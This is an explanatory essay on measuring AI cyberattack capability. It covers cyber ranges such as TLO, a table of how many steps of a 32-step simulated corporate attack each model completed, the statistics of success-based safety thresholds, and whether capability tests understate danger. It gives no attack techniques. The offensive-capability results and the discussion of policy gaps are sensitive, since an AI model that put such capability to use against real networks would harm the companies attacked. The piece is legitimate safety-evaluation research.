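Evaluators can test a complete cyberattack more safely by building a simulated network, called a cyber range. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on TLO, a range in which an agent must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The table shows results with a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), except for GPT-4o, which had 10 million.

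| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average for Mythos Preview probably comes from an earlier evaluation, in which it completed 3 of 10 attacks. If it had completed six, those attacks would account for 192 of the 220 steps, and the other four attempts would average only seven steps each.

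Within about two months, complete attacks rose from none in ten attempts to six in ten. Long chains of steps make such jumps likely. A model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 90% of the time completes the whole chain 3% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the chain 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52% of the time.

A range gives a clearer threshold than a written test because, when a model completes an attack, there is no need to argue about whether the task represents the right ability. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards as soon as a model completes any attack on TLO under fixed conditions. To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they chose, even one success puts the lower end above zero, so the requirement has no effect.

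One success is still a reasonable trigger, since attackers can try more than once. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success.

Failures on a cyber range are weaker evidence. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for models that failed all ten attempts, but a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the token budget tested. Performance improved by up to 59% as models went from using 10 million tokens to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off.

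Success on a cyber range also doesn't show how often attacks on real companies would succeed. And a clear result has no formal consequence if the developer's policy has no matching threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber capability and introduced safeguards. Mythos Preview had a better result, but it triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because that policy had no cyber threshold.

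### Understated, overstated or late?

Rule-out tests treat a model's failure as evidence of safety. If their tasks were chosen because models fail them, that inference would often be wrong, and dangerous capabilities could look smaller than they are. But there is little sign that the tests described here were built that way. Where they underestimate models, the likelier causes are refusals, short time limits, small budgets and simple harnesses, which also held down scores on ARC-AGI-3.

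Selection has more influence when evaluators decide which tests to keep. Anterola and colleagues exclude Cybench and a set of long written questions about biological threats because they require their main indicators to be unsaturated, which makes sense for tracking further progress. They still report that models have mastered the excluded material. A developer who published results only from the unsaturated tests would hide this, just as a filtered benchmark leaves out how well models do on the dropped items.

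Biology offers some support for the opposite claim, that hard tests exaggerate danger. Someone who knew only that o3 had outscored 94% of virologists would probably have expected it to help novices more in the laboratory than models of that period did. But this doesn't show that AI-resistant design caused the exaggeration, because an easy written test would have left out laboratory work and exaggerated practical ability too. On computer-based tasks, the gains from AI were large.

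Such tests might also mislead mainly about when models improve. On TLO, the cyber range, the count of complete attacks did not change until April 2026, but the number of steps models completed had by then been rising for well over a year. TLO's tasks were not filtered against current models. The improvement looks sudden because the score counts only complete successes, as it does on the Remote Labor Index. Filtering a test against current models can give the same false impression.

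A test that detects danger late also understates it. If a model becomes dangerous a year before it passes the test, the result understates the danger for that year. The error ends once the model passes, but that helps little if the developer has already released the model.

No study appears to have tested any of these three claims directly. Researchers would have to take a pool of tasks based on a threat model, make a second version without the tasks that current models can solve, and compare how well the two versions predict uplift in a trial or success in complete attacks on a cyber range. In cyber security they could do this now, using short hacking challenges as the pool and success in attacks on a range as the outcome. In biology they could test predictions about laboratory exercises that use harmless organisms, but nobody can safely test predictions about a complete attack.
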